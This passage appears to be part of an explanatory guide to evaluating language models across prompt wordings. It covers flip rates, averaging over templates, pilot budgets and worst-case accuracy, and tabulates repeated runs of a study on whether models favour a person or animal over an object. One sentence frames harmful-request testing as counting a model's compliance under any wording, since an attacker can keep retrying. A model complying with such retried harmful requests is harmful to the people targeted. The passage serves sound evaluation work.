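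The flip rate is easier to interpret alongside accuracy, because a weak model can have a low rate by being wrong under every phrasing. Sadrieh avoids this problem by also measuring variation only on examples that the model solves under at least one template.

Some benchmarks deliberately average over different tasks as well as different wordings. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) found that scores on *AlienBench*, in which models invent alien creatures, depend on the wording of the prompt, so they average over six prompts. But these prompts also set different tasks. One asks for a creature as different from Earth's as possible, and others specify a planet without light or with ten times Earth's gravity. The average therefore describes performance over a chosen mix of tasks, and the spread between the six prompts doesn't measure prompt sensitivity.

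When the budget is limited, a small pilot can show where extra responses would help most. In Messing's simulations on MMLU, a 30-question pilot clearly supported using every available question before adding templates. At large budgets, this approach roughly halved the error compared with using a single template. Spending the same budget on running each prompt three times was the worst choice.

### When to report the worst case

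Worst-case accuracy, the share of problems that a model solves under every wording, is useful when users choose their own words and a single failure could have serious consequences. A hospital might need to know whether any ordinary phrasing of a question about a dose leads to a wrong answer. For harmful requests, the equivalent is the share that the model complies with under at least one wording, since an attacker can keep trying.

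As with the BenchDrift scores, an evaluation should report the number of wordings behind any such figure, and the number of runs behind any figure for repeated attempts with one wording. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran each of 285 prompts four times in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*. The prompts asked models what to deal with first when a person or animal was in little danger but an object was about to be damaged.

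| Model | Chose the person or animal, share of responses | At least once in four runs, share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% | 35% |
| MiniMax M3 | 44% | 85% |

If runs were independent and each showed the behavior at the model's overall rate, the last column would show 77% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 90% for MiniMax M3. GPT-5.6 Sol's figure is far below 77% because it nearly always made the same choice when given the same prompt again, while MiniMax M3 often switched. A report that gave only the 85%, without the number of runs, would make the behavior seem almost twice as common as it is in single responses.

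Two worst-case figures may not be comparable even if they use the same number of wordings. Ten light paraphrases are an easier test than ten prompts full of typing errors. Mizrahi and colleagues found that removing incorrect paraphrases hardly changed how models ranked on average or maximum accuracy. For worst-case accuracy, however, one faulty wording can make a problem count as failed, so every wording needs a careful check. For users who will settle on one template without testing it, the 5th percentile of accuracy across templates, which PromptEval estimates, is a steadier guide to poor performance because it doesn't keep falling as templates are added. However, it doesn't identify which individual problems fail.
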